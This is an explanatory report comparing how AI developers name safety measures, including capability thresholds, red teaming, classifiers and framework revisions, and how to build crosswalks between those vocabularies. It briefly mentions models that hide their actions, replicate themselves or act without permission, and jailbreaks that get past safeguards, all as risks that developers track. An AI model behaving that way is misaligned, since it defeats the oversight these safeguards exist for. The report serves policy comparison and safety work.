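# Merging AI developers' names for safety measures into one vocabulary

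## What are safeguard vocabularies, and how is one mapped to another?

A safeguard is any measure meant to make harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. A safeguard vocabulary is the set of terms an organisation uses for safeguards, along with any definitions it gives. The companies that build AI systems, their industry bodies, standards institutes and governments all have such vocabularies. These developed separately, so two companies may use different names for much the same measure, or the same name for different measures.

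Mapping one vocabulary to another means recording, term by term, how the words of the first relate to the words of the second. Mapping several developers' terms to a single common list lets readers compare the developers, but two measures that share a label may still work differently. Few researchers have measured this problem for AI. The practice is older in medicine, where people have mapped clinical codes from one system to another for decades.

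### The main kinds of safeguard

Some safeguards act on the model, the trained program at the core of an AI system. In one common training method, people rate a model's answers, and the developer then adjusts the model to give more answers like those rated highly. This can teach a model to refuse a request for bomb-making instructions. Other safeguards, called filters, are separate programs that check what a user types, or what the model is about to answer, and block anything that looks dangerous. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the evidence on AI risks, filters are very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them.

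Testing means searching for weaknesses before someone exploits them. A developer might ask chemists to try to get a nerve-agent recipe from a new model, a mock attack known as red teaming. Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, so a developer may encrypt the weights and let only a few staff access them. Access restrictions limit who can use which abilities, such as by checking a customer's identity before unlocking an advanced biology tool. Monitoring takes place after release, when the developer watches how people use the system and closes the accounts of those who use it for crime. Governance covers rules and duties inside the organisation, such as a policy that protects employees who report a danger to the authorities.

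Developers usually combine several of these measures, hoping that if one fails, another will work. Many also publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on how they plan to assess and reduce severe risks from their most capable models. The first appeared in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers signed voluntary commitments to publish one. *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are large AI developers, describes the frameworks as typically covering only a few risks, all severe and irreversible.

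Most frameworks are built around a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. For example, if evaluators find that a model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer promises tighter security, limits on release and real-time monitoring. In the usual process, described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the developer first tests whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the developer applies safeguards, tests how well they hold up, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In 2025 several developers announced that they could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold, and added safeguards as a precaution. The wording of a framework therefore has practical consequences, but developers word and number their thresholds differently.

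### Glossaries, taxonomies and crosswalks

A glossary lists terms and defines them for the document it appears in, so two documents can define the same term differently. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with contributors from Chinese and international companies and institutes, opens with a ten-entry glossary. Its entry on red teaming describes dedicated individuals or teams who look for vulnerabilities and opportunities for misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the term similarly but allows the attackers to be automated systems. An exercise run entirely by software is therefore red teaming under the second definition but arguably not under the first.

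A taxonomy also arranges the terms in categories and subcategories. The Frontier Model Forum sorts safeguards into five types: limiting what a model can do, training its behaviour, detecting and stopping misuse, controlling access, and helping outsiders defend themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts technical safeguards into three groups: safer models, monitoring and control during use, and tools for watching the wider ecosystem. The two schemes can classify the same safeguard differently. Sandboxing, which means running an AI agent in a closed environment where it cannot affect the outside world, counts as access control in the Forum's scheme and as monitoring and control in the report's. The Forum's scheme also leaves out risk governance and organisational security, so a governance term from another scheme would have no matching category in it.

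A crosswalk is a table of mappings between two or more vocabularies. The term comes from people who catalogue collections. *Setting the Stage*, from the arts institution Getty, defines it as a chart or table that maps the fields of one data standard to fields with a similar function or meaning in another. Each mapping goes from a source vocabulary to a target vocabulary. As Getty's *Metadata Matters* explains, the work of making a crosswalk is comparing definitions, and the table shows the result.

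Existing mappings in cybersecurity often link two items without stating how they are related, according to *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), a guide from the US standards agency NIST. They give the example of a standard that maps its rule on "identity governance" to a NIST rule on "account management". A reader has to go back to both documents to find out whether the rules are equivalent, whether they only overlap, or whether one is part of the other or a precondition for it. Scarfone and colleagues add that people don't define even the words "mapping" and "crosswalk" consistently.

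### Four ways for two terms to match

The W3C, which sets technical standards for the web, published a remedy for this in 2009. Its *SKOS Simple Knowledge Organization System Reference* provides a small set of named relations for linking two vocabularies. Four matter most here, and a crosswalk between the indexes of two imaginary recipe websites contains an example of each.

| Source term (first website) | Relation | Target term (second website) | Reason |
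|---|---|---|---|
| Aubergine | exact match | Eggplant | Two names for one vegetable |
| Casserole | close match | Stew | Most cooks accept either word, though a casserole goes in the oven |
| Cheddar | broad match | Cheese | The target takes in cheddar and much else |
| Fruit | narrow match | Apples | The target is only one kind of fruit |

The label always describes the target. In a broad match the target means something wider than the source, and in a narrow match something narrower. In an exact match the two mean the same, and in a close match nearly the same. (A fifth relation, related match, links terms that belong together without either containing the other, such as "bread" and "ovens".)

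W3C's test for the first two relations is whether people can swap the terms when searching. An exact match requires high confidence that they can do so across a wide range of searches, and a close match requires only that they can do so in some. W3C wrote the standard for thesauri and library catalogues, where the worst result of a loose match is usually a few irrelevant documents. The test is weak for safeguards because two terms may be interchangeable for someone looking up documents about filters even if the filters differ a good deal in what they catch.

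Exact and close matches hold in both directions, so if aubergine matches eggplant, eggplant matches aubergine. A broad match becomes a narrow match when reversed. In the third row, every recipe under "Cheddar" can safely move to "Cheese", but a recipe under "Cheese" may call for brie, so it cannot safely move to "Cheddar". Reversing the row without changing its label would mean that cheddar is a wider category than cheese. In *Glossary and Bibliography for Controlled Vocabularies*, Harpring (2018) calls this kind of link an "asymmetric relationship", meaning one that differs depending on the direction in which it is read.

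Types of match also differ in whether they can be chained. Under the W3C standard, if A is an exact match for B and B for C, then A is an exact match for C. No other type of match carries over this way. For example, casserole is close to stew and stew is close to soup, but soup is a poor substitute for casserole. W3C excluded close matches from chaining to avoid what it calls "compound errors".

This rule affects any common taxonomy, because a common taxonomy connects developers' terms only through its own categories. If an analyst finds that two developers' terms are each close to the same category, the terms are not necessarily close to each other. The analyst can infer even less from two broad matches. Placing both "Brie" and "Cheddar" under "Cheese" creates a many-to-one mapping, in which several source terms go to a single target. The merged index no longer distinguishes between them,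 so a visitor can still find every cheese recipe but cannot search for only the cheddar ones.

### Measuring how good a mapping is

Someone has to check the mappings, whether a person or a program made them, usually by comparing them with a list of correct matches drawn up by experts. Precision is the share of proposed matches that are correct, and recall is the share of correct matches that were found. Suppose the experts' list for the two recipe websites has ten matches, and a program proposes eight, six of which are on the list. Its precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and its recall is 6/10, or 0.60.

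The F-measure combines the two figures as their harmonic mean:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

Researchers prefer the harmonic mean to an ordinary average because it stays near the lower of the two figures. A program that proposed only one match and got it right would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1. The ordinary average of those is 0.55, while the F-measure is about 0.18.

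Often there is no trusted list to compare with, so researchers use coder agreement instead, which is how often people who independently map the same terms choose the same target. If two people map twenty terms and pick the same target for fifteen, they agree on 75%. Some studies correct this figure for the agreement expected by chance. High agreement shows that the instructions were clear enough for two people to follow in the same way, but their choices may still be wrong if both misread a definition alike.

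### Why people want a common vocabulary

One reason to map vocabularies is to make safety evaluations easier to compare. The World Internet Conference wants countries and companies to coordinate their evaluations so that the evidence is comparable and open to review, which is hard if nobody can tell whether two reports describe the same test. The Frontier Model Forum, in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, notes that current evaluations differ in method, purpose and terminology, and sees a shared understanding of the types as a first step. Mapping can also save work. Scarfone and colleagues write that without good mappings, organisations struggle to tell, among other things, how far meeting one standard helps them meet a second, and what the first leaves out. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) already offers one taxonomy intended as a common frame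 of reference.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks a standard taxonomy ninth among the most cost-effective projects in AI security. The team, mostly from the security company Irregular and the research institute RAND, complains that people in different communities use the field's main words in different senses. "AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from hackers, or the consequences of advanced AI for national security. "Alignment" can mean fitting a system to one user's wishes or to the values of society. "Control" can mean the general problem of steering AI systems, or a specific set of guardrails for a future system of human-level generality. Funders, researchers and officials who do not notice these differences may miss chances to work together.

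The ranking came from a small number of people. Five scoping interviews, out of thirty invitations, helped the team to draw up a first list of 60 projects. Fourteen experts from industry, government and civil society then met in a workshop, added ideas and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and two researchers counted the efforts already under way. The team converted the importance scores to a much steeper scale, on which 1 to 5 became −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, and calculated:

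cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The taxonomy project scored 0.51, with an average importance of 15.2, compared with 46.9 for the project the experts thought most important. Its raw score ranked tenth of 68, but the published table shows it as ninth because the table omits a higher-scoring project on auditing, which is also in the agenda's list of the most important projects.

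Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that small panels and a steep scale make such results sensitive to individual judgments. An average above 10 is possible only if at least one expert gave the project a 5. If one such expert had given a 4 instead, the average would have dropped by at least six points, the score would have fallen below 0.3, and the taxonomy would have left the top ten. The ranking is reasonable evidence that informed people think clearer terms would be useful and fairly cheap. But they were judging a project nobody had yet carried out, and one that concerns the vocabulary of a research field more than the names developers give to particular safeguards.

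The same agenda warns against "premature standardization". Some disputes over words are misunderstandings that a better definition would clear up, but others reflect real disagreement about assumptions or goals. For the latter, Gekker and colleagues want a glossary to record the competing meanings, with the context for each, instead of choosing one.

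## How do AI developers' vocabularies differ?

AI developers use different words for similar things and the same word for different things, and they sometimes change what a word means. These differences are easiest to see in frontier safety frameworks, because companies publish both the frameworks and their revisions.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has compared AI developers' safety frameworks since August 2024. For the December 2025 edition of its study, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, it looked for nine elements in the frameworks of twelve companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

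| Element | Frameworks with it (of 12) | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment safeguards | 12 | None |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
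| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

METR records whether each framework contains each element. Six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) have all nine elements, so the table does not distinguish them. A "present" entry means only that the company has written something on the subject. It does not show which harms the measure is for, how strong it is, or how firmly the company has committed to it.

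All twelve frameworks include deployment safeguards, but the risks they address differ. Anthropic's were for weapons, automated AI research and cyber operations, while Cohere's were for malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Capability thresholds vary just as much, even among xAI, Microsoft and Magic, which all count as having them. xAI relies heavily on numerical test scores. Microsoft chose verbal descriptions because it wanted flexibility while risk assessment methods are still at an early stage. Magic calls its levels "illustrative" and promises to develop detailed tests later.

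METR warns that some of the policies differ substantially, and it reprints excerpts from them under each heading. These excerpts are more useful than the counts for anyone matching the companies' terms to one another.

### Different words for similar things

Companies have no common name even for a capability threshold. In the excerpts that METR collected, Google DeepMind calls them "Critical Capability Levels" and Amazon calls them "Critical Capability Thresholds". Microsoft sorts models into low, medium, high and critical risk, and Meta has moderate, high and critical risk thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, "High" and "Critical", for each area of risk. Anthropic used to use codes such as "CBRN-3" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, gives the thresholds descriptive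 names such as "non-novel chemical/biological weapons production".

Sometimes two names do mean the same thing. "Tier 2" for weapons in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements, has almost the same wording as "High" in the *Preparedness Framework*. A crosswalk could safely record the two as an exact match.

Different companies' terms rarely match so closely. Several developers have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI calls this area "AI Self-improvement", Google DeepMind calls it "Machine Learning R&D", Amazon calls it "Automated AI R&D", and Anthropic calls it "Automated R&D in key domains". The developers have much the same worry, but they define their thresholds differently.

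A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement if it is either a superhuman research scientist or brings about a generation's worth of improvement in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3.

Anthropic also gives two alternatives. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In the second, AI progress has doubled in speed, or looks set to, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic compares that speed with both the speed it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, the total gain is 3 × 3 = 9-fold,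 and a year at double speed brings a 9 × 9 = 81-fold gain.

OpenAI's second condition appears to require a fivefold speed-up, and Anthropic's a twofold one. A company whose progress had tripled could be past Anthropic's threshold and still well short of OpenAI's. The comparison is rough because OpenAI measures against 2024 and Anthropic against a baseline it has to estimate. Anthropic's threshold also covers research on energy, robotics and weapons, although the company currently tests only for AI research. The two terms are a close match at best, and recording them as exact would hide the difference in the speed-up they require.

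### The same word for different things

Developers use "critical" for thresholds that trigger different commitments, so an analyst who matched the word across companies would equate a promise to stop development with a promise to add safeguards. At OpenAI, "Critical" is the upper of two levels, and the company promises to halt further development of a model that reaches it until it has specified strong enough safeguards. Meta likewise promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. Google DeepMind and Amazon use the word as part of their general name for a threshold. When an Amazon model crosses a "Critical Capability Threshold", the development team applies appropriate safeguards, which is closer to what OpenAI does at "High".

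OpenAI and Google DeepMind also use "tracked" differently. An OpenAI "Tracked Category" is a whole area of risk, such as cybersecurity. To qualify, the area must involve a harm that is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with existing tools, and either immediate or beyond remedy. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a "Tracked Capability Level" is a level of ability within an area. One such level concerns stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to hide its actions and recognise its own circumstances. Google DeepMind (2025) added these levels in an April 2026 update to its announcement of the framework, so METR's December 2025 comparison omits them.

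Microsoft and OpenAI also use the same title for different kinds of document. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is its main policy on severe risks, and the nearest counterpart at OpenAI is the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the separate compliance document that contains "Tier 2".

### One threshold in detail: help with biological or chemical weapons

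Most frameworks have a threshold for models that help people make biological or chemical weapons. The companies' wordings are similar enough to suggest a mapping between them, but they differ on at least four points: who receives the help, whether the weapon is already known, which types of weapon count, and what the model's help is compared with (the baseline). The help is often called uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with the baseline alone.

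In the table below, Anthropic's wording is from July 2026 and OpenAI's is from April 2025. OpenAI was still applying its framework in September 2026. The Microsoft and Google DeepMind rows show the wording METR quoted in December 2025, and both companies have issued new versions since. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

| Developer and level | Actor's skill | Known or novel weapon | Weapon types | Baseline named in the threshold |
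|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | "Novice": anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Known | Biological, chemical | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Expert, or no human at all if the model can do the work through connected equipment | Highly dangerous and novel for an expert; regulated or novel for a model working alone | Biological, chemical (biological only for a model working alone) | None |
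| Microsoft, "High" | Medium-skilled (for example, STEM education), or expert with a PhD | Known for the medium-skilled; novel for the expert | All four CBRN types | None |
| Microsoft, "Critical" | Low-skilled, or expert | Known for the low-skilled; highly dangerous and novel for the expert | All four CBRN types | None |
| Google DeepMind, "CBRN uplift level 1" | No skill given; low to medium resources | Depends on the company's reference scenarios | All four CBRN types | No generative AI |
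| Anthropic, "non-novel" | Basic technical background (for example, an undergraduate STEM degree) | Known | Biological, chemical, with potential for catastrophic damage | None |
| Anthropic, "novel" | Well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Novel | Biological, chemical, with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |

OpenAI and Microsoft both have a level called "High" that covers known weapons, but whether the two match depends on how one reads "novice" in OpenAI's definition. A model has to do more of the work for a less skilled person, so it reaches a threshold about unskilled people later than one about graduates. If "novice" has its everyday meaning of a beginner, OpenAI's "High" belongs with Microsoft's "Critical", which covers low-skilled people making known weapons.

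OpenAI, however, defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which sounds like Microsoft's medium-skilled person with a STEM education. That would group the two "High" levels with Anthropic's "non-novel" threshold. This is the better reading, because OpenAI's definition should count for more than the everyday sense of "novice". It still doesn't settle where people near the boundary belong, because Microsoft gives an example of medium skill but no lower limit. A technician with a year of laboratory training probably has a basic technical background, but Microsoft might call the same person low-skilled.

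Even on the better reading, the two levels do not match exactly. Microsoft's "High" also covers helping an expert develop a novel weapon, which OpenAI covers only under "Critical", and only if the novel threat is highly dangerous. Microsoft also includes radiological and nuclear weapons, which OpenAI has put in a "Research Category", a list of risks it studies but does not yet treat as Tracked Categories. A model that helped experts build a new kind of radiological weapon would reach Microsoft's "High" without reaching any weapons threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The relation from OpenAI's level to Microsoft's is therefore a broad match.

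Other frameworks divide skill differently. In METR's excerpts, Meta has a single outcome for "low and moderate skill actors", two groups that Microsoft separates. G42 describes someone with only introductory biology experience. Google DeepMind refers to resources but not skill, so it is unclear whether its threshold covers both a wealthy amateur and an expert with little money. Grouping all of these under a heading such as "non-expert help with known weapons" would make them easy to find, but readers could no longer tell which company had promised to act first.

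The choice of baseline matters too. In a hypothetical trial, volunteers attempt a harmless task that stands in for one step in making a weapon. The success rate is 10% with the tools of 2021, 15% with today's search engines but no generative AI, 20% with the best AI models of 2023, and 30% with the new model.

| Baseline | Success with baseline | Success with new model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
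| Tools of 2021 | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Today's tools without generative AI | 15% | 30% | 15 points |
| Best AI models of 2023 | 20% | 30% | 10 points |

If a company treated 15 points as meaningful, the same model would cross the threshold on the first two baselines but not the third. None of the framework passages compared here sets such a figure for weapons, which makes the problem harder because a company can describe uplift as "meaningful" or "significant" without saying how much help it means.

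If evaluators compare each new model with whatever the public can already use, the uplift may look small every time, even as the help available to a would-be attacker keeps growing. Measuring against a fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's 2021 one, shows the total increase. Microsoft's "High" and Anthropic's "non-novel" threshold name no baseline, so evaluators can't tell from the wording alone which comparison to make.

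Anthropic's categories have also become narrower. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund note that the February 2026 rewrite removed radiological and nuclear risks without explanation. They suggest that Anthropic may no longer think these risks are likely to end in catastrophe. An old crosswalk that links "CBRN-3" to Microsoft's CBRN levels should therefore not carry the link over to "non-novel chemical/biological weapons production", even though the description of the person being helped has hardly changed.

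### The meanings of red teaming

Published definitions of red teaming differ on whether the attackers have to be people. The companies' own documents vary more in what is attacked. In the plans Anthropic published in October 2024 on its page of policy updates, "red teaming" has at least three meanings (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic has used "red-teaming" in three senses. In the computer security sense, outside specialists simulate attacks on the company's systems, including attacks by insiders and through software suppliers. Anthropic also planned "physical security red-teaming" alongside regular sweeps of its premises for intruders. In the third sense, which most people in AI have in mind, testers try to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic planned to use their findings to update its misuse classifiers.

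In its 2026 policy, Anthropic lists red teaming among the ways it keeps track of jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques that get around a model's safeguards. Once its models can automate research, Anthropic wants its own red teamers to be better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. (A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws.) The same policy also mentions "adversarial red-teaming to test our auditing methods", in which the target is Anthropic's own way of checking whether a model has bad tendencies.

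OpenAI's documents use "red teaming" in two more ways. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* treats red teaming by human experts as evidence of whether a model has reached a capability threshold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI "red-teamed" its research environments, the computer systems in which it trains and tests models, during a two-week pause in one kind of training. OpenAI is also building automated tools that use its models to attack the boundaries of these environments. It calls this "continuous security testing", although this would fit most definitions of red teaming.

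The meaning of a successful attack depends on its target. When experts get dangerous instructions from a model, the result is evidence that the model needs stronger safeguards if the test was of its abilities, or that its safeguards don't work if they were switched on. A successful break-in at the developer's office provides no evidence about the model.

Developers also give red teaming different roles in their decisions. In October 2024 Anthropic still required systems to pass intensive red teaming before general release. OpenAI uses it as evidence in its threshold decisions, along with automated evaluations and expert advice. A comparison with a single "red teaming" column would show only that both companies do it. A more useful entry would state what was attacked, who attacked it and what the company does with the result.

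### Words whose meaning changed

The meaning of Anthropic's term "AI Safety Level" (ASL) has changed. In the company's first policy, published in September 2023, ASLs referred both to models and to the safeguards they needed, so it was natural to speak of an "ASL-3 model". In October 2024 Anthropic restricted the term to groups of technical and operational safeguards, and introduced "Capability Thresholds" for the abilities that require them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept this usage. Someone merging vocabularies in 2023 could reasonably have matched "ASL-3" with another company's capability threshold, but a year later they would have had to match it with a set of safeguards.

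The contents of a level also changed while its name stayed the same. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revised version excluded all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that, for weapons, the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a widely usable jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft by an employee.

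Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy removed most of the role of its AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to Williams and Freund, earlier policies specified safeguards for two levels beyond current abilities, although Anthropic never clearly defined the standards for ASL-4. The new policy no longer sets safeguards level by level. For more capable models, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, but it does not specify how.

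Anthropic gives flexibility as its reason. It says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough, and that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved "overly rigid". It also admits that, without fixed lists, developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment and mitigation. It would prefer outside bodies to judge developers' arguments, probably under government regulation, with independent auditors or standards organisations as a shorter-term option.

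Anthropic still uses the old ASL label for safeguards already in use. It promises to maintain or improve its "ASL-3 protections", which include classifiers, access controls for trusted users, red teaming, bug bounties, threat intelligence and security controls. In 2024 the company had separate ASL-3 standards for security and deployment, but the phrase now covers both. Anthropic says the specifics may change as long as the measures stay at least as robust, so "ASL-3 protections" now means a minimum strength, judged against what Anthropic already does. Another company could list the same kinds of controls and still have weaker protections.

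Anthropic now uses an outside vocabulary for higher security. Williams and Freund explain that what the old policy called the ASL-4 security standard now appears as RAND Security Level 4, the level on RAND's scale for protection against state-level thieves. The change makes comparison easier, since other developers can use the same scale. But Anthropic also changed the measure from its own commitment, which had an escape clause, to a recommendation for the whole industry. A crosswalk that linked the old name to the new one would match the security level correctly but would not show that the commitment had weakened.

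OpenAI has also changed its terms. In April 2025, it split its "Model Autonomy" risk area into three: self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation (a model's ability to survive, copy itself and gather resources). Self-improvement became a Tracked Category, while the other two became Research Categories. A term previously mapped to "Model Autonomy" could now match any of the three, with different consequences for each.

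OpenAI's use of "safeguard" has widened. The *Preparedness Framework* generally lists "security controls" separately from "safeguards", but in August 2026 OpenAI described monitoring, alignment and security measures as three safeguards. The description of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, lists "model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards, and monitoring", applying the word to only one of the four items. Counting OpenAI's safeguards by searching for the word would therefore give a different answer for each document.

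Some revisions correct wording that readers had interpreted in different ways. In February 2026 Anthropic described its research threshold as AI compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic later acknowledged that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, and doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. In April it clarified that it meant the rate of progress. In July it revised the threshold again to exclude cases in which AI tools merely keep progress steady while other sources of progress slow down. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". An outside analyst who maps the term to another developer's threshold has to record which version was in force.

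METR's table lists Anthropic among the eight companies with conditions for halting development, based on Anthropic's May 2025 policy. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause if it cannot keep risks acceptable. The current policy still contains conditions for delay, but they depend on competitors. Anthropic says it will delay development as needed if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar promise if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. An analyst updating the table could defensibly leave the entry as "present", and readers would not learn that the conditions had changed.

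## When are two differently named safeguards the same?

Two safeguards can work the same way, serve the same purpose, sit in the same place in the system, protect against the same threat, or perform equally well in tests. A pair often matches on some of these criteria but not others, so whether the two count as the same depends on which criteria the analyst uses.

A developer that wants to stop people from getting a model's help with a chemical weapon can train the model to refuse. It can also run a misuse classifier, a filter that checks requests or answers for signs of misuse.

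| Test | Are refusal training and a misuse classifier the same? |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | No. Training changes how the model itself behaves, while the classifier sorts text. |
| Purpose | Yes. Both keep dangerous instructions from the user. |
| Place in the system | No. The refusals come from the model's weights, and the classifier runs alongside the model. |
| Threat | Partly. Both apply to an ordinary user, but a thief who copies the weights leaves the classifier behind. |
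| Demonstrated strength | Unknown until someone attacks both under the same conditions. |

Two safeguards against the same kind of request can be treated as equivalent by a journalist who only wants to know whether a company tries to stop those requests. An engineer counting the barriers an attacker faces needs separate entries, because a merged entry would show one barrier for a company that has both.

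Even the word "classifier" covers several mechanisms. The Frontier Model Forum describes three that could all be used to catch weapons requests. A prompted classifier is an ordinary language model instructed to judge whether a text is harmful. A custom-trained classifier has learned from examples and gives a probability. A linear probe reads a language model's activations, the intermediate values the model computes while producing an answer.

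Someone comparing what safeguards are for would treat prompted classifiers, custom-trained classifiers and probes as one safeguard, but someone planning next year's maintenance would want them listed separately. Prompted classifiers are quick to set up, but checking every message with one takes a lot of computing power. Custom-trained classifiers take longer to develop, but they usually need less computing power and can check an answer while the model is still writing it. Probes need even less and may detect a problem when the text looks harmless, though developers generally have to retrain them for each new version of the model.

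Two classifiers can also pass the first four tests but differ in strength, even if one is an update of the other. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes such an update. When Fable 5 launched, its classifiers blocked almost all biology queries, including many that were almost certainly harmless. Anthropic calls this zone of precautionary blocking the "safety margin". In August it retrained the classifier to shrink the margin, and "fallbacks", in which a less capable model takes over the request, dropped by about 85% in its tests.

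That figure measures how much less often the safeguard interrupts people, but not how many dangerous requests it catches. Suppose users send 100 harmful biology requests in one week, and the launch classifier triggers 2,000 fallbacks, 98 of them for harmful requests. Its recall is 98% and its precision is about 5%. An 85% drop leaves 300 fallbacks. If the new classifier still catches 98 harmful requests, recall is unchanged and precision rises to 33%. If it catches only 80, precision still rises, to 27%, but 20 harmful requests get through instead of two.

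The 85% figure is consistent with both cases. Anthropic also verified that the new classifier would "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content (dual-use work can serve good or bad ends), but "generally" could mean 98% of the time or 80%.

### A crosswalk for misuse classifiers

The first step in a crosswalk is to describe what each safeguard does by answering the same questions for all of them. Five questions distinguish misuse classifiers well: what they inspect, what happens after a detection, who gets wider access, which harms they cover, and how their strength was measured.

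Anthropic trains its classifiers using a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content to allow and which to safeguard against, and calls the technique Constitutional Classifiers. On Fable 5, the biology classifiers check both requests and answers. When one fires, the system sends the request to Opus 5, which has weaker biology skills. A user whose request is "blocked" may therefore still get an answer, but from a model less useful to an attacker. Life scientists verified by Anthropic can get more permissive safeguards on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but not on Fable.

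Fable 5 also has cybersecurity classifiers, and Anthropic sorts the requests they cover into four categories. It aims to block "prohibited" uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", which includes penetration testing by security professionals for their clients. It expects to allow many "low-risk dual use" requests but blocks a large share of them as a safety margin. The classifiers are not meant to block "benign" work such as debugging. Fraud without malware, solving captchas and stealing from cryptocurrency wallets fall outside all four categories, although separate classifiers cover some of these. A developer that counted online fraud as cyber misuse would therefore have a wider category under a similar name.

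OpenAI's clearest recent case is GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI says it therefore strengthened its protections with training that makes the model refuse harmful requests more reliably, additional protections against misuse, and monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these measures address both malicious users and a model that acts without permission. Fortune (2026) reports that the small group of testers with full access to Astra's cyber abilities includes the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

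ShieldGemma, an older example from Google, is a family of classifier models that other developers can run. The Frontier Model Forum lists both it and Constitutional Classifiers as custom-trained classifiers. ShieldGemma predicts whether a text falls under particular types of harm, and whoever runs it chooses what to do with the prediction. It is therefore a component of a safeguard, and it does not show how Google protects its own Gemini models.

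| Safeguard | Inspects | After a detection | Who gets wider access | Harms covered | Evidence of strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, detection and intervention (general description) | Requests, answers, past conversations, activations, written reasoning and more | Block or change the answer, end the session, flag for human review, or alert the police | Verified users, such as medical researchers | Misuse, and harmful behaviour by the model itself | Precision, recall and the share of jailbreaks detected |
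| Anthropic, biology classifiers on Fable 5 | Requests and answers | Switch to a weaker model | Verified life scientists, on other models | Harmful and dual-use biology | Fewer fallbacks, plus a check on harmful content |
| Anthropic, cyber classifiers on Fable 5 | Requests | Block | Nobody yet, for high-risk work on Fable 5 | Malware, sabotage, hacking and similar uses | Outside researchers' reports of jailbreaks |
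| OpenAI, misuse protections and monitoring on Astra | Activity, among other things | Can stop the activity | Selected testers | Cyber misuse, and unauthorised actions by the model | A retrospective test against a past incident |
| Google, ShieldGemma | Text going into or coming out of a model | The operator decides | The operator decides | Separate predictions for each type of harm | Accuracy compared with other classifiers |

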